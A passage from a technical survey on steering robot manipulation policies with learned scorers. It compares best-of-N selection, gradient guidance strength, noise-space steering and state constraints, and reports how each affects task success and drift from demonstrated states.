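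*ReSteer* (2026) comes closer to a mid-run handover, although it changes the instruction, not the guidance. It takes states the robot reached while doing one task, gives the policy the instruction for another, and runs each combination of state and instruction ten times. With ten runs, a success rate near 50% for a single state would have a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a study of drift would need to average over many states.

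### Testing scorers on guided runs

Robotics researchers seldom measure a scorer under the conditions that guidance creates. *No Free Checker* covers about 150 verifiers, and every accuracy figure and training gain it collected came from candidates that no search had picked for their high scores. Its literature search ended in early July 2026, and Bakshi and Bose, and Khattar and colleagues, have since supplied some of the missing measurements, all in simulation.

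The survey proposes scoring a policy before and after training, both with the verifier used in training and with a panel of verifiers the policy never trained against. The share of the improvement that transfers is

panel's gain / training verifier's gain

If the training verifier's average score rises by 0.20 and the panel's by 0.05, the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. This ratio is unstable when the training verifier's gain is small, so the survey recommends reporting both gains alongside it. A panel can also miss errors that its members share with the training verifier.

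A second proposal is to measure the verifier's error on runs from before and after training, labelling both sets the same way. For run-time guidance, engineers could compare unguided and guided runs instead. The error could rise because the states are new, because the chunks were chosen for their high scores, or both. To separate these causes, engineers could sample chunks from the base policy in both sets of states, without selecting them by score, and compare the verifier's error on those chunks.

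## How does the strength of gradient guidance affect success?

Best-of-N can only pick from the action chunks sampled from the base policy. Gradient guidance isn't limited to those chunks, so its weight largely determines how far an action can depart from the demonstrations. In published sweeps, success often rises with the weight and then falls, but one method kept its gains up to the strongest setting tested, and another lowered success on a group of tasks at every setting.

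### Generating one guided chunk

*QPILOTS* fully specifies how to guide a flow policy with a learned critic. The policy turns noise into a chunk of actions in ten steps. Let x be the unfinished chunk and τ the progress so far, from 0 to 1.

1. The policy network predicts the velocity v at x.
2. The software follows v in a straight line to the end, which gives an estimate of the finished chunk: x + (1 − τ) v.
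3. Ten critics score this estimate. The software takes their average minus (in most experiments) half their standard deviation, and computes the gradient G of that number with respect to x.
4. The software rescales G to the length of v. Call the result g.
5. The software moves x by a tenth of v + α g and returns to the first step.

The very first move is unguided, because pure noise carries no information yet about which chunk will come out.

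Under the tilted distribution from the first section, a critic that rates all chunks almost equally barely changes the robot's behaviour. With the rescaling, the push has length α|v| however small the gradient was, so a negligible preference moves the chunk as far as a strong one. Multiplying all the critics' scores by ten would change practically nothing. The weight α is therefore not an inverse temperature. *QPILOTS* acknowledges that the rescaled version falls outside its convergence proof, but justifies rescaling as more stable in practice.

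When α is below 1, every step still moves partly in the policy's own direction. At α = 1, a critic gradient that points exactly against the policy's velocity cancels it, and above 1 such a gradient moves the action chunk opposite to the policy's velocity.

### Gradients at half-formed actions

The critic was trained only on finished actions, so its gradients at noisy ones are unreliable. Skipping the estimate and taking the gradient at the unfinished chunk x would be simpler, but that gradient would be misleading even with a perfect critic.

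Suppose a finished action is a single number, and the policy produces 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The paths of a flow cannot cross in one dimension, so the lowest third of the noise values, those below −0.43, become 1, the middle third become 2 and the rest become 3. Suppose also that 1 is the best action. A noise value of −1 would become 1 without guidance. But a gradient taken at the noise value pushes it upward, because −1 is less than 1, and a large enough push early on moves it among the values that become 2.

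Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, show the same failure in a one-dimensional flow with three likely outcomes. Their score is the exact distance to the best action. Using the gradient at the noisy action led to a suboptimal result with all three weights they tried, so changing the weight did not fix this error.

The straight-line estimate avoids the mistake. In the example, the estimate at the start equals the average outcome, 2, for every noise value, and the gradient there correctly points down toward 1.

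A more exact alternative runs all the remaining generation steps and differentiates the critic's score through them. This takes a lot of compute, and Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting direction can change sharply when a little noise is added to x. Their method uses the straight-line estimate and also ignores how that estimate changes with x (the Jacobian). It applies the critic's gradient at the estimate directly to x. Across 20 tasks, this direction was less sensitive to noise than the others they compared.

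The straight-line estimate is also inaccurate early in generation, when the same x may still become a reach from the left of the apple or from the right. The estimate averages the two, so the critic rates a chunk that no demonstrator would have executed. A second version of *QPILOTS* trains an extra network to draw several possible finished chunks and combines their scores. On 50 simulated tasks, this version succeeded 48% of the time after training on recorded data, compared with 44% for the single estimate. After further practice in the simulator, the figures were 90% and 89%.

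Another remedy is to train the scorer on noisy, unfinished chunks. *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (Han and Niranjani, 2026) does this to adapt π0 to altered robots, using a classifier as the scorer. The classifier learns to tell chunks that succeeded on the altered robot from chunks that succeeded on the original one, with noise added to both. It has therefore been trained on the kind of unfinished chunk at which guidance uses its gradient.

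### Actions the base policy would never generate

Choosing the best of five candidates can make a chunk at most five times as likely as it was under the base policy. A gradient has no such bound. To see how fast the limit disappears, suppose again that an action is one number. The base policy produces values near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the critic rates larger numbers higher everywhere. Starting from a noise value of 1, the ten steps described above lead to these actions:

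| Weight α | Finished action | Distance from the policy's average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.065 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 2.0 | 9.0 | about 900 |

The best of a million ordinary samples would lie only about five standard deviations out. With α = 0.1 the action is still an ordinary one, while tripling the weight gives an action the policy would practically never produce. (The published algorithm would cut the last value back to 1, because it clips finished actions to a fixed range.)

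Later velocities point back toward the demonstrated actions and remove most of each early push, but nothing corrects the push at the last step. The outcome also depends on the starting noise. From a noise value of −1, the velocity already points in the same direction as the critic's gradient, and the action ends within 0.02 of zero at all five weights. A real chunk has hundreds of numbers and the gradient usually points partly sideways, so the table illustrates a mechanism but does not predict the size of the effect on a robot.

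Guidance can improve success by pushing actions outside the range of ordinary samples. Han and Niranjani ran π0 on a simulated arm whose wrist motors had a quarter of their normal strength. Without guidance, the robot succeeded in 42% of episodes. Picking among eight samples with a classifier gave 35.5%, and adding the gradient of the same classifier gave 73.5%. Selection didn't help because the eight samples were so similar that the classifier rated them nearly the same.

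Following a critic's gradient can be safer than using the critic to choose among sampled action chunks. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun et al., 2026) compared the two approaches using MolmoAct2, a large VLA, on a benchmark of altered LIBERO scenes. The unguided policy averaged 75.0% success. Executing the chunk that the critic scored highest out of four reduced this to 4.3%, while gradient methods with the same critic reached about 76%. Sampling more chunks increased the selected chunk's apparent advantage according to the critic but lowered success further. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gradient makes small corrections close to the policy's usual path, where the critic has data, while selection favors rare candidates that the critic overrates.

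The collapse also shows that bad choices accumulated. In the unaltered scenes, the policy failed 2.8% of the time. A single choice by the critic among four candidates could at most quadruple that, to 11.2%, but the robot failed in 91.8% of these episodes. We can't tell from these figures whether the later choices were worse because the robot had drifted or whether the critic chose badly from the start.

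### What happens as the weight increases

*QPILOTS* compared guidance weights from 0.1 upward on ten families of simulated tasks, from walking through mazes to stacking cubes. In most families, success peaked between 0.1 and 0.5 and declined gradually on either side. But in one family of puzzles, success was flat below 1.0 and appeared only at 2.0, the largest weight tried, so the sweep doesn't show at what weight success would start to fall. No other family was tested at 2.0.

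In these experiments, the guidance weight affected the critics' training as well as the robot's actions at run time. The guided robot collected data for further training, and the critics' training targets were calculated as if guidance would continue. The critics could therefore learn from the states their own gradients led to. With a fixed critic, success might well decline more steeply as the weight increases.

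Kim and colleagues changed only the run-time weight, from 0.25 to 4.0, with SmolVLA and a separate fixed critic for each task. They compared three ways to compute the push:

- The straight-line estimate, with the Jacobian, gave no consistent gain and sometimes did harm.
- Zhou and colleagues' version, without the Jacobian, did best at an intermediate weight but fluctuated across the range.
- Their own method, Adjoint Guidance Flow, improved average success at every weight and did better than the others at both ends of the range.

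Adjoint Guidance Flow trains a small network in advance to predict how changing an unfinished chunk would affect the critic's score of the finished chunk, accounting for all the remaining generation steps. The training averages over slightly shifted copies of the unfinished chunk, which smooths out abrupt changes in direction.

On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, the version with the Jacobian had a lower success rate than the unguided policy at every weight tested, reaching at most 68.0% compared with 71.6%. Kim and colleagues treat QPILOTS as equivalent to the version without the Jacobian, but the formula in *QPILOTS* for the single-estimate version includes the Jacobian. Their results without the Jacobian may therefore not apply to QPILOTS.

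The weights don't transfer between the two papers either. Both papers express the push relative to the velocity, but a weight of 4 did well in one, while success on most tasks in the other peaked at 0.5 or less. A push four times as long as the velocity at every step would overwhelm the policy, so the two scales probably differ.

Success often rises and then falls as the guidance weight increases, but not always. A large weight can work if the gradient keeps pointing in the right direction, but a gradient that points in the wrong direction does harm at any weight. The earlier experiment with random pushes also suggested that the direction of a push matters at least as much as its size.

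### A fixed step

In *VG-Steer*, the guidance score measures how closely a chunk reproduces the distances between gripper and objects in an earlier successful run. The policy, π0.5, succeeded in 26.3% of episodes when objects had moved or the task had changed. Adding the raw gradient, scaled by a fixed multiplier, lowered this to 23.8%. The gradient's length varies between situations, so any fixed multiplier pushes too far in some and not far enough in others.

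The 2.5-point drop could easily be due to chance, because the fixed-step figure comes from about 240 episodes and the difference has a standard error of roughly three points. A larger drop appeared when *VG-Steer* reproduced the guidance by Liu and colleagues described in the first section. The full system, which also resamples its candidates, reached 29.8% success, compared with 19.4% for the gradient alone. In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, resampling had seemed to matter much less than the gradient. In the reproduction, resampling may be discarding chunks that the gradient has made worse.

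Choosing the step length separately at each generation step raised VG-Steer's success rate from 23.8% to 35.0%. The software searches along the gradient's direction for the length that most improves the guidance score. Normalising the direction as well gave 37.5%, though this further increase is within the margin of error. Better control of the step therefore took the same geometric score from no benefit to a gain of about ten points.

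### Tuning the weight on other tasks

Reported success rates usually come from the guidance weight that worked best in the same tests. Kim and colleagues checked how much of the gain remains when each task instead uses the weight that did best on average across the other tasks in its group. The table gives success rates in percent.

| LIBERO group | Unguided | Zhou and colleagues' gradient, best weight for the group | Same, weight from other tasks | Adjoint Guidance Flow, best weight for the group | Same, weight from other tasks |
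|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 76.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Object | 89.6 | 93.6 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Spatial | 71.6 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| LIBERO-10 | 33.6 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 33.6 |

The average gain from Zhou and colleagues' gradient shrank from about 3 points to 0.6, and in two groups success fell below the unguided rate. Both drops could be due to chance, since the margin of error for a single group is three to five points. The gain from Adjoint Guidance Flow shrank less, from 3.6 points to 2.8, because its best weight seldom depended on which task was left out.

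Choosing the best weight separately for each task gives even higher success rates, such as 42.0% for Adjoint Guidance Flow on LIBERO-10. But each task has only 50 episodes, so the results are noisy, and picking the highest of several inflates the success rate even if the weight makes no difference.

### From short tasks to long ones

A guidance weight tuned on short tasks can fail on long ones even if each guided decision is as good as it was on the short tasks. Suppose a task has one difficult grasp, which the base policy gets right 70% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong without guidance. Moderate guidance raises the grasp's success rate to 80% but adds a 0.1% risk of a fatal error at every decision. Strong guidance raises the success rate to 90% but adds a 0.5% risk at every decision.

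| Decisions | No guidance | Moderate guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 79% | 86% |
| 40 | 70% | 77% | 74% |
| 100 | 70% | 72% | 55% |

Engineers who tuned the guidance weight on the ten-decision task would choose strong guidance, which performs worse than no guidance on the longest task. State drift would make this problem worse.

The outcome reverses if the long task also contains more of these difficult grasps. With three in 100 decisions, the unguided robot succeeds 34% of the time, and strong guidance raises this to 44%. Whether guidance helps depends more on the share of decisions that need correcting than on the total number of decisions.

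Experiments with guidance have had mixed results. Han and Niranjani made the robot's controller half as stiff and delayed its commands by 0.3 seconds. With this altered controller, guidance raised success from 73% to 93% on short pick-and-place tasks. On the much longer tasks in LIBERO-10, success fell by 5.5 points with guidance, but the drop is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 13-point loss to a 2-point gain. Han and Niranjani trained a separate classifier and selected a new weight for each group of tasks, so a weight carried over from the short tasks cannot explain the drop.

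Kim and colleagues used the guidance weights from simulation on a real arm without further tuning. In the short task, the robot put a ball on a plate. In the long one, it opened a box, placed the ball inside and closed the lid. Adjoint Guidance Flow, at a weight of 4, raised success from 78% to 88% in the short task and from 44% to 76% in the long one. The gain appears larger in the long task, though each figure there comes from only 25 episodes. The unguided robot had trouble at every stage of the long task, so guidance had plenty to correct. For example, the robot opened the box in 15 of 25 attempts without guidance and in all 25 with it.

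The guidance weights chosen for QPILOTS did not decrease as tasks got harder. The weight was 0.3 for tasks with two cubes and 0.5 for those with three or four, and slightly higher in the giant ant maze than in the large one. Since *QPILOTS* trained separately for each task family, these values are weak evidence of whether one weight would work for both short and long tasks. No published sweep appears to have varied task length while keeping the policy, the scorer and the difficulty of each step fixed.

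### Small pushes in the wrong direction

Limiting the size of each push doesn't make guidance safe. Han and Niranjani cap every push at 20% of the policy's own step, but guidance still cut success from 68.5% to 36% on a simulated arm with a locked wrist. The guided chunks included a wrist rotation that the locked joint could not perform, and guidance applied a similar push each time the robot planned, every five actions.

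Switching guidance on only after the first grasp returned success to 67%, which was still no better than the unguided 68.5%. Most of the drop in success therefore came from guiding the approach and the grasp. In this case, the timing of guidance mattered much more than any further reduction in its strength.

### Varying the strength from state to state

A robot needs a different amount of correction when crossing free space than when closing its fingers around an object. *VG-Steer* describes how, during grasping and insertion, too much steering disrupts the fine movements the policy has learned, while too little fails to correct the error that made steering necessary.

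The software varies the strength of guidance in two ways. A gate activates each geometric relation only as the gripper approaches the relevant object, and the search for a step length returns zero if no step would improve the guidance score. This second rule, called a "do-no-harm" guard, still allows a push toward a poor grasp if that grasp would raise the score. In simulated settings where the unguided policy already succeeded 75% to 95% of the time, guidance helped little and could still spoil a correct motion.

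A test on a real arm shows how much the right strength depends on the state. The robot had to put a cable in a bag, and *VG-Steer* measured how far each cable lay from the positions in the training data, in standard deviations. Within two standard deviations, the robot succeeded in all nine trials with guidance and in all nine without it. Between 2 and 4.5, guidance raised successes from 8 to 17 out of 27. Farther out, the robot failed all twelve trials either way, apparently because the policy lacked a usable grasp for guidance to build on.

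An ideal rule would therefore need to recognise when the base policy is about to fail and whether the scorer can be trusted in that state. Gao and colleagues' selector, described earlier, addresses the first need by replacing a chunk only when it predicts failure. The pessimistic average in *QPILOTS*, which resembles Bakshi and Bose's cautious ensemble, addresses the second. But *QPILOTS* then rescales the guidance to full length, so disagreement among the critics can change only its direction, not its strength. As future work, *QPILOTS* proposes tying the guidance weight to the local shape of the critic.

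Predicting when guidance will help has been difficult. Han and Niranjani set a rule for when to guide before collecting their data, and the rule failed. Among altered controllers, guidance helped most when the unguided robot succeeded in a third to two thirds of episodes. But two arms with weak wrists had unguided success rates within that range, 41% and 47%, and guidance lowered them to 25% and 37.5%.

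Training the scorer on better data sometimes raised success more than tuning the guidance strength could. On the weak-wristed arm mentioned above, Han and Niranjani retrained the classifier with successful chunks from guided runs, which raised average success from 52.5% to 70.7%. The same amount of extra practice without guidance gave only 57.8%. The unguided robot had never succeeded at one particular training task, so its runs gave the classifier no successful examples of that task.

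## Does choosing only actions the policy would propose prevent drift?

A gradient can push an action chunk far from anything the base policy would produce. One safeguard is to execute only chunks the policy would propose, which best-of-N does automatically.

There is a simple argument that this prevents drift completely. Suppose the demonstrators sometimes reach state s, sometimes choose chunk a there, and chunk a sometimes leads to state s′. Then

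P(they reach s′) ≥ P(they reach s) · P(they choose a in s) · P(a leads to s′)

All three factors are positive, so the demonstrators sometimes reach s′ too. If the robot starts where demonstrators also started, the same argument applies to each decision in turn. A robot that stays within the demonstrators' action support therefore never leaves the set of states they could have reached, however the scorer ranks the actions.

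The weakness is that the demonstrators "could have" reached many states that never appear in the recordings. The product above shrinks with every decision, and a policy learns only from the recordings.

### What 200 demonstrations cover

Suppose that at each decision a scorer favours the eighth of the demonstrators' possible chunks that cut the corner most. If the demonstrators' choices at successive decisions are independent, the probability that all of their first three chunks come from that eighth is (1/8)³, or 1/512. A set of 200 demonstrations would then have a 68% chance of containing no such opening.

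A guided robot often produces such openings. The best of eight candidates falls in the top eighth 66% of the time, so best-of-8 makes all three choices in 28% of runs. Each choice by itself appears in one demonstration in eight, but the policy may have no example of what to do after all three.

Real demonstrations may cover such openings better or worse than this. If one operator in eight always takes shortcuts, about 25 of the 200 recordings will show all three shortcuts in a row. Different sequences can also end in the same state, as when a funnel-shaped socket centres the peg.

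*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways a robot can reach states outside its dataset. The robot can take unfamiliar actions, it can get an unusual start or outcome by chance, or something external, such as wind or a person, can disturb it. Restricting which actions the robot chooses addresses only the first of these.

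### The policy's support is not the demonstrator's

The argument also depends on knowing which action chunks the demonstrators could have produced. Nobody can observe that set, and the robot has only a network that imitates the demonstrators. In theory, a flow policy gives every possible chunk a positive probability density, because it smoothly transforms Gaussian noise, which covers the whole space. A rule that forbids only chunks with zero density would then forbid nothing.

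A smooth network also produces actions between the demonstrated ones. If some noise values produce a reach from the left of the apple and others a reach from the right, a few values in between must produce action chunks that drive the gripper into the apple. Ordinary sampling rarely produces these chunks, but a scorer that rates direct routes higher will pick them when they appear.

Camera images can also leave out information that demonstrators used to choose their actions. Demonstrators may grip a full bottle firmly and an empty one lightly. If the bottles look the same, the policy can propose a light grip for either, even though no demonstrator would grip the full bottle that way.

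### A divergence budget for the whole episode

How far best-of-N can move the robot from the base policy has an exact limit. Give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's chunks that score lower. For an ordinary chunk, every rank is equally likely. The best of N candidates has a rank below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so its rank has density N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence from the base policy is the average logarithm of this density over the selected chunks:

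KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses E[log u] = −1/N. Ties between scores can only make the divergence smaller. For N = 8, the divergence is 1.20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

Now compare whole runs. The guided and unguided robots start from the same states and obey the same physics, so these factors cancel when one divides the probability of a run under guidance by its probability without:

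log [ P_guided(run) / P_base(run) ] = Σ log [ guided(a_t | s_t) / p(a_t | s_t) ]

The total divergence between guided and unguided runs is the sum of the divergences at each decision, averaged over guided runs. Over 40 decisions with N = 8, this total is at most 48 nats. The visited states are only part of each run, and ignoring the rest can't increase the divergence, so the shift in visited states is also at most 48 nats.

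The bound holds, but it is very loose. If guidance always took the robot into some region, the bound would imply only that the base policy goes there at least once in about 10²¹ runs. With 200 demonstrations, a region needs a probability of about 1/200 to appear once on average, which corresponds to log 200, or 5.3 nats. The last column of the table gives the number of decisions for which the budget stays below 5.3 nats, assuming that the base policy matches the demonstrators.

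| N | Nats per decision | Nats over 40 decisions | Decisions before the budget exceeds 5.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 7.7 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 32 | 6 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 48 | 4 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 100 | 2 |
| 75 | 3.33 | 133 | 1 |

The actual shift may be far smaller because KL divergence ignores physical distance. If all eight candidates lie within a millimetre of each other, choosing one still produces a divergence of 1.20 nats, although the choice barely changes the arm's movement.

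The robot may also correct earlier pushes. For example, a toy policy might remove 20% of its offset from the demonstrated path at every step, however large the offset, and propose candidates that vary with standard deviation σ. Without guidance, its offset has a standard deviation of about 1.7σ. If best-of-8 selection always favours the left, the average push is 1.42σ per step and the offset settles around 7.1σ. That is serious drift, but the divergence between the guided and unguided offsets levels off at roughly 9 nats while the budget keeps growing. If the scorer alternates between favouring left and right, the offset swings by only 0.8σ either way, and the budget is still 48 nats.

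### Limits on single actions

The idea of limiting a policy's actions comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings with rewards. A critic trained this way often overrates actions that aren't in the recordings, and a policy that maximises the critic's score learns to choose them. Two methods from 2019, BCQ and BEAR, address this problem by keeping the policy's actions close to those in the data.

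*VGFM* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026) still uses this idea. Its flow policy learns from a critic and the recorded actions at the same time, and a weight sets the balance between them. The target is the tilted distribution from the first section. The training objective averages over states in the dataset, so it has no term for states the policy might reach on its own.

Action limits also differ in what they forbid. The base policy would produce the wild swipe described earlier once in a million draws. A pure support rule permits it at any frequency, while a density threshold, which rejects every chunk below a minimum density, can exclude it. Best-of-8 can raise its probability to at most eight in a million. But a cap on KL divergence could let the robot swipe 10% of the time, because that requires a divergence of only 1.06 nats, less than that of best-of-8. Two methods with the same divergence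 can therefore carry very different risks.

Selection strength matters even among actions the policy would propose. If the candidates follow a bell curve, the largest shortcut keeps growing with the number of candidates, N, so the scorer increasingly picks rare actions at the edge of the distribution, where the policy had the least data. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, the declines at large N occurred with chunks that all came from the base policy.

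A density threshold stops this growth. Suppose it rejects the outer 5% of candidates on each side, which limits each push to 1.64σ for any N. In the toy example from the second section, a steady push above 0.2 drives the robot out of the band where the policy removes 20% of the robot's offset at each step. With σ = 0.1, the threshold limits each push to 0.164, so the offset cannot exceed 0.82. With σ = 0.15, it allows pushes of up to 0.247, and a strong search can drive the robot out of the band. A limit on single actions can therefore prevent drift only if the policy can correct the largest push the limit allows.

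### Steering through the input noise

Some methods change only the noise from which the base policy generates its chunk. If the generation process adds no further randomness, the images and starting noise determine the chunk. DSRL, introduced in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025), trains a small network to choose the noise and treats the frozen policy as part of the robot's environment.

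One base policy, trained on ten demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl, succeeded in two of ten trials. After about 40 practice episodes, the steered policy succeeded in nine. Steering π0 raised its success rate at switching on a toaster from 5 to 18 out of 20 trials.

Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that a standard diffusion policy produces only in-distribution actions by construction, whatever noise it receives. But they caution that the policy was trained on bell-shaped noise and may be unreliable on values that such noise rarely contains, so DSRL keeps each noise value between −b and b. They found that b between 1 and 3 generally worked well when the robot could practise, and between 0.5 and 1.5 when it learned only from recordings.

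The limit b acts as a guidance strength. If an action is a single number that rises with the noise, then at b = 1.5 the search can choose an action that only 6.7% of ordinary draws would exceed. At b = 3, it can choose one that only 0.13% would exceed. Unlike best-of-N, the search can choose such an extreme action at every decision.

The noise can also be unusual even if each number in it is ordinary. In the simulated tasks, π0 needs 50 × 32 noise numbers to generate a chunk. To make training easier, DSRL chooses 32 numbers and repeats them 50 times, a pattern that independent draws would practically never produce. Success on one simulated task still rose from about 20% to about 100%. Unusual noise evidently doesn't have to produce bad actions, but it is hard to attribute this improvement to staying within the training noise.

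DSRL's success isn't evidence that the noise limit prevents drift either. In the robot experiments, DSRL's critic learned from whether whole tasks succeeded, in states the steered robot had reached, so it could learn to avoid drift that hurts the task.

Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, search for the noise at run time, without a training stage. Their policy turns noise into a chunk of actions in one pass, so the software can quickly compute how changing the noise changes the robot's path. The software adjusts 8 to 32 noise samples until at least one gives a path that meets every constraint, or it runs out of steps. A penalty keeps the length of each noise vector near its usual value. Among the samples that work, the robot uses the one that changed least from its initial value.

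The main tests added obstacles that were absent from the demonstrations. Three methods used the same one-step policy. The table gives success in percent, or average coverage of the target for the pushing task. Any run that violates a constraint counts as a failure. Action projection adjusts the finished action chunk directly until it meets the constraints.

| Task | Unsteered | Best of 32 | Action projection | Noise search |
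|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 15 | 29 | 47 | 62–69 |
| Moving a can | 6 | 12 | 90 | 86–90 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, obstacle not visible | 8 | 6 | 60 | 80–86 |

The first two rows use policies that receive the simulator's state instead of images. On the can task, editing the chunk directly worked as well as searching the noise, so departing from the policy's own outputs isn't always harmful. Direct editing did worse on the pushing task, where small changes can spoil the contact with the block. In one LIBERO run, action projection avoided the obstacle but took the robot into an unfamiliar state, where it ran out of time.

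Best-of-32 and the noise search both execute only chunks the policy generates, yet their success rates on LIBERO-Spatial differ by more than 70 points. The policy could generate collision-free chunks, but too rarely for 32 draws to find them. Staying within the policy's support therefore doesn't determine how far the robot may move from its usual behaviour. The noise search helped in these tests because the score was a geometric check for collisions. With a learned scorer that overrates rare chunks, the same search could select those chunks even when they are bad.

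### Limits on future states

A rule about states can allow stronger guidance than a rule about actions. In the toy example, suppose the software ignores the scorer whenever the offset exceeds 0.7. The policy's own corrections then bring the robot back, and the largest safe push rises from 0.2 to 0.44, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.44 = 1. On a real robot, it is difficult to measure the offset from camera images and to know where the band ends.

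Checking whether the next state looks familiar isn't enough, because an action can be common in the data and still lead somewhere with no familiar way out. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, addressed this by scoring each action by the least familiar situation it will eventually force on the robot. Let P(s, a) be the density of a state and action in the data. Their measure is

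G(s, a) = min over later actions of [ max over time of −log P(s_t, a_t) ]

A high G means that even the best choice of later actions must pass through a rare situation.

Suppose action A has a density of 0.30 but leads only to situations with a density of 0.01. Action B has a density of 0.20, and the robot can stay above 0.15 afterwards. Requiring a density of at least 0.10 at the current step allows both actions. Applying the same threshold through G allows only B, because A leads to situations below 0.10.

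Kang and colleagues compute G backwards, much as reinforcement learning computes action-values:

G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

If G is exact and the robot's motion has no randomness, an action that passes the threshold always leaves at least one later action that also passes. Planning further ahead with the ordinary density test doesn't guarantee this. For any planning length, Kang and colleagues construct a dataset in which every planned step looks familiar, but the robot then has only very rare actions left.

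How much freedom the rule leaves the robot depends on how people collected the data. Kang and colleagues show this in a simple system that spirals outward when left alone. The system could stay in the densest region of the data from only a small set of states when the data came from random actions, but from most of that region when the data came from a noisy controller that kept steering it back. Demonstrations that include corrections therefore help a state constraint for the same reason they help an unguided policy.

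Other offline methods changed the training instead. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) gave unfamiliar states lower values than familiar ones, so that a policy trained on those values would avoid the unfamiliar states. SCAS, a method from Mao and colleagues, trains the policy to return to familiar states. It adds random noise to a recorded state and trains the policy to choose an action that a learned dynamics model predicts will lead to the recorded next state. The training gives more weight to next states with higher values.

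TD3+BC and CQL limit only actions during training. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to the training objective, and CQL lowers the critic's scores for unfamiliar actions. Policies trained with either method on recordings of HalfCheetah still often left the recorded states for states of very low value, while policies trained with SCAS stayed almost entirely within the data.

Leaving the data did not always lower the score, though. On the same dataset, TD3+BC scored 90.7 and SCAS 91.7. Across 12 datasets for three walking robots, SCAS led by 112 points in total, but all of that lead came from the four datasets for Hopper, where a fall ends the episode. Unfamiliar states seem to lower the score most when the robot cannot recover from a mistake there.

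SCAS trains a new policy, and Kang and colleagues tested their constraint on planners that used learned dynamics models, so neither result comes from reward guidance of a frozen imitation policy. More recent methods, such as Latent Policy Barrier and Lin and colleagues' ReGuide, come closer to that setting by steering a robot toward demonstrated states at run time.

### What a tight constraint costs

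The safest way to stay in familiar states may be to do nothing. Kang and colleagues found that Hopper fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to the goal with a medium one, and stood still with a strict one. Standing still kept it within the data but didn't accomplish the task.

A tight constraint also preserves the demonstrators' faults. An earlier method called SDC steers the agent back to recorded states without regard to their value, while SCAS favours higher-value ones. On a dataset of mediocre Hopper runs, SDC scored 64.7 and SCAS scored 102.5. The two methods differ in other ways, but Mao and colleagues also found that giving value a large enough weight was crucial to SCAS's performance.

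In DSRL, steering overcame most of the harm from poor demonstrations. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained separate base policies on recordings from experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators. With steering, the policy trained on the inexperienced operators' data improved more slowly at first but eventually reached about the same success rate as the others, though it still took slightly longer to complete the task.

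Choosing only actions the policy proposes makes new behaviour harder to reach. If a task needs a chunk that the base policy produces 1% of the time, best-of-8 will find it in only 7.7% of decisions. Executing it 90% of the time would require a divergence of 3.8 nats per decision, over three times that of best-of-8. A divergence limit would restrict this useful change as much as a harmful one of the same size. Intervening only where the policy needs help would reduce the total divergence over an episode. Three such interventions would total 11.5 nats, compared with 48 for best-of-8 at all 40 decisions.

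*Proxy Policy Steering* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four real tasks, including folding jeans and putting a pod in a coffee maker, on which the base policy, π0.5, failed every trial. The version of DSRL that learns only from recordings did not improve performance on any of them.

A 100% failure rate doesn't prove that the policy never proposes the right actions. If a task needs ten correct chunks and the policy produces each one 30% of the time, only about six runs in a million will succeed, even though each chunk is easy to find. In two of Wagenmaker and colleagues' simulated tasks, DSRL raised success from 0% to 53% and 88% using only recordings. Success stayed at 0% in two others. In Ning and colleagues' real-robot comparison, DSRL had only 50 demonstrations per task to learn from, and its training became unstable after about 1,000 steps, so more data or practice on the robot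 might have helped.

Their own method is meant to produce actions that the base policy would not sample. They train one small network to copy the base policy on the new task, then train a copy of that network further on 50 demonstrations. The difference between the two networks' velocities estimates how the demonstrations would change the base policy's behaviour. At each generation step, they add γ times this difference to the base policy's velocity.

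Success rose by an average of 55 percentage points across 12 tasks, and the robot completed each of the four real tasks at least some of the time. A small policy trained from scratch on the same demonstrations had many more failures in unfamiliar states. Adding the difference to the base policy cut those failures by 87%, according to the researchers' own classification. So a robot can depart from the base policy's usual actions and still end up in familiar states more often than one that only imitates the new demonstrations.

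The extra signal here came from people performing the task, so it is a much safer guide to new actions than a reward that nobody has tested on those actions. Even so, the best results in simulation came from applying only about half the estimated difference (γ between 0.4 and 0.6).

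## Can guidance or retraining bring the robot back to familiar states?

Gradient guidance can also counter drift if the score measures how close an action chunk will bring the robot to demonstrated states. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) uses this kind of guidance, keeps the base policy frozen, and needs no task reward.

### Steering toward the nearest demonstrated state

Raw camera images would be a poor test of familiarity, since a shadow can change thousands of pixels. Sun and Song compare latent states instead. A latent state is the list of numbers that the policy's image encoder, the first part of its network, computes from the images. Before the run, software computes the latent states of all demonstrated observations. Each decision then takes four steps:

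1. The encoder computes the current latent state z.
2. The software finds the nearest demonstrated latent state z* and computes the squared distance δ(z) = ‖z − z*‖².
3. If δ(z) is below a threshold, the robot executes the base policy's chunk unchanged.
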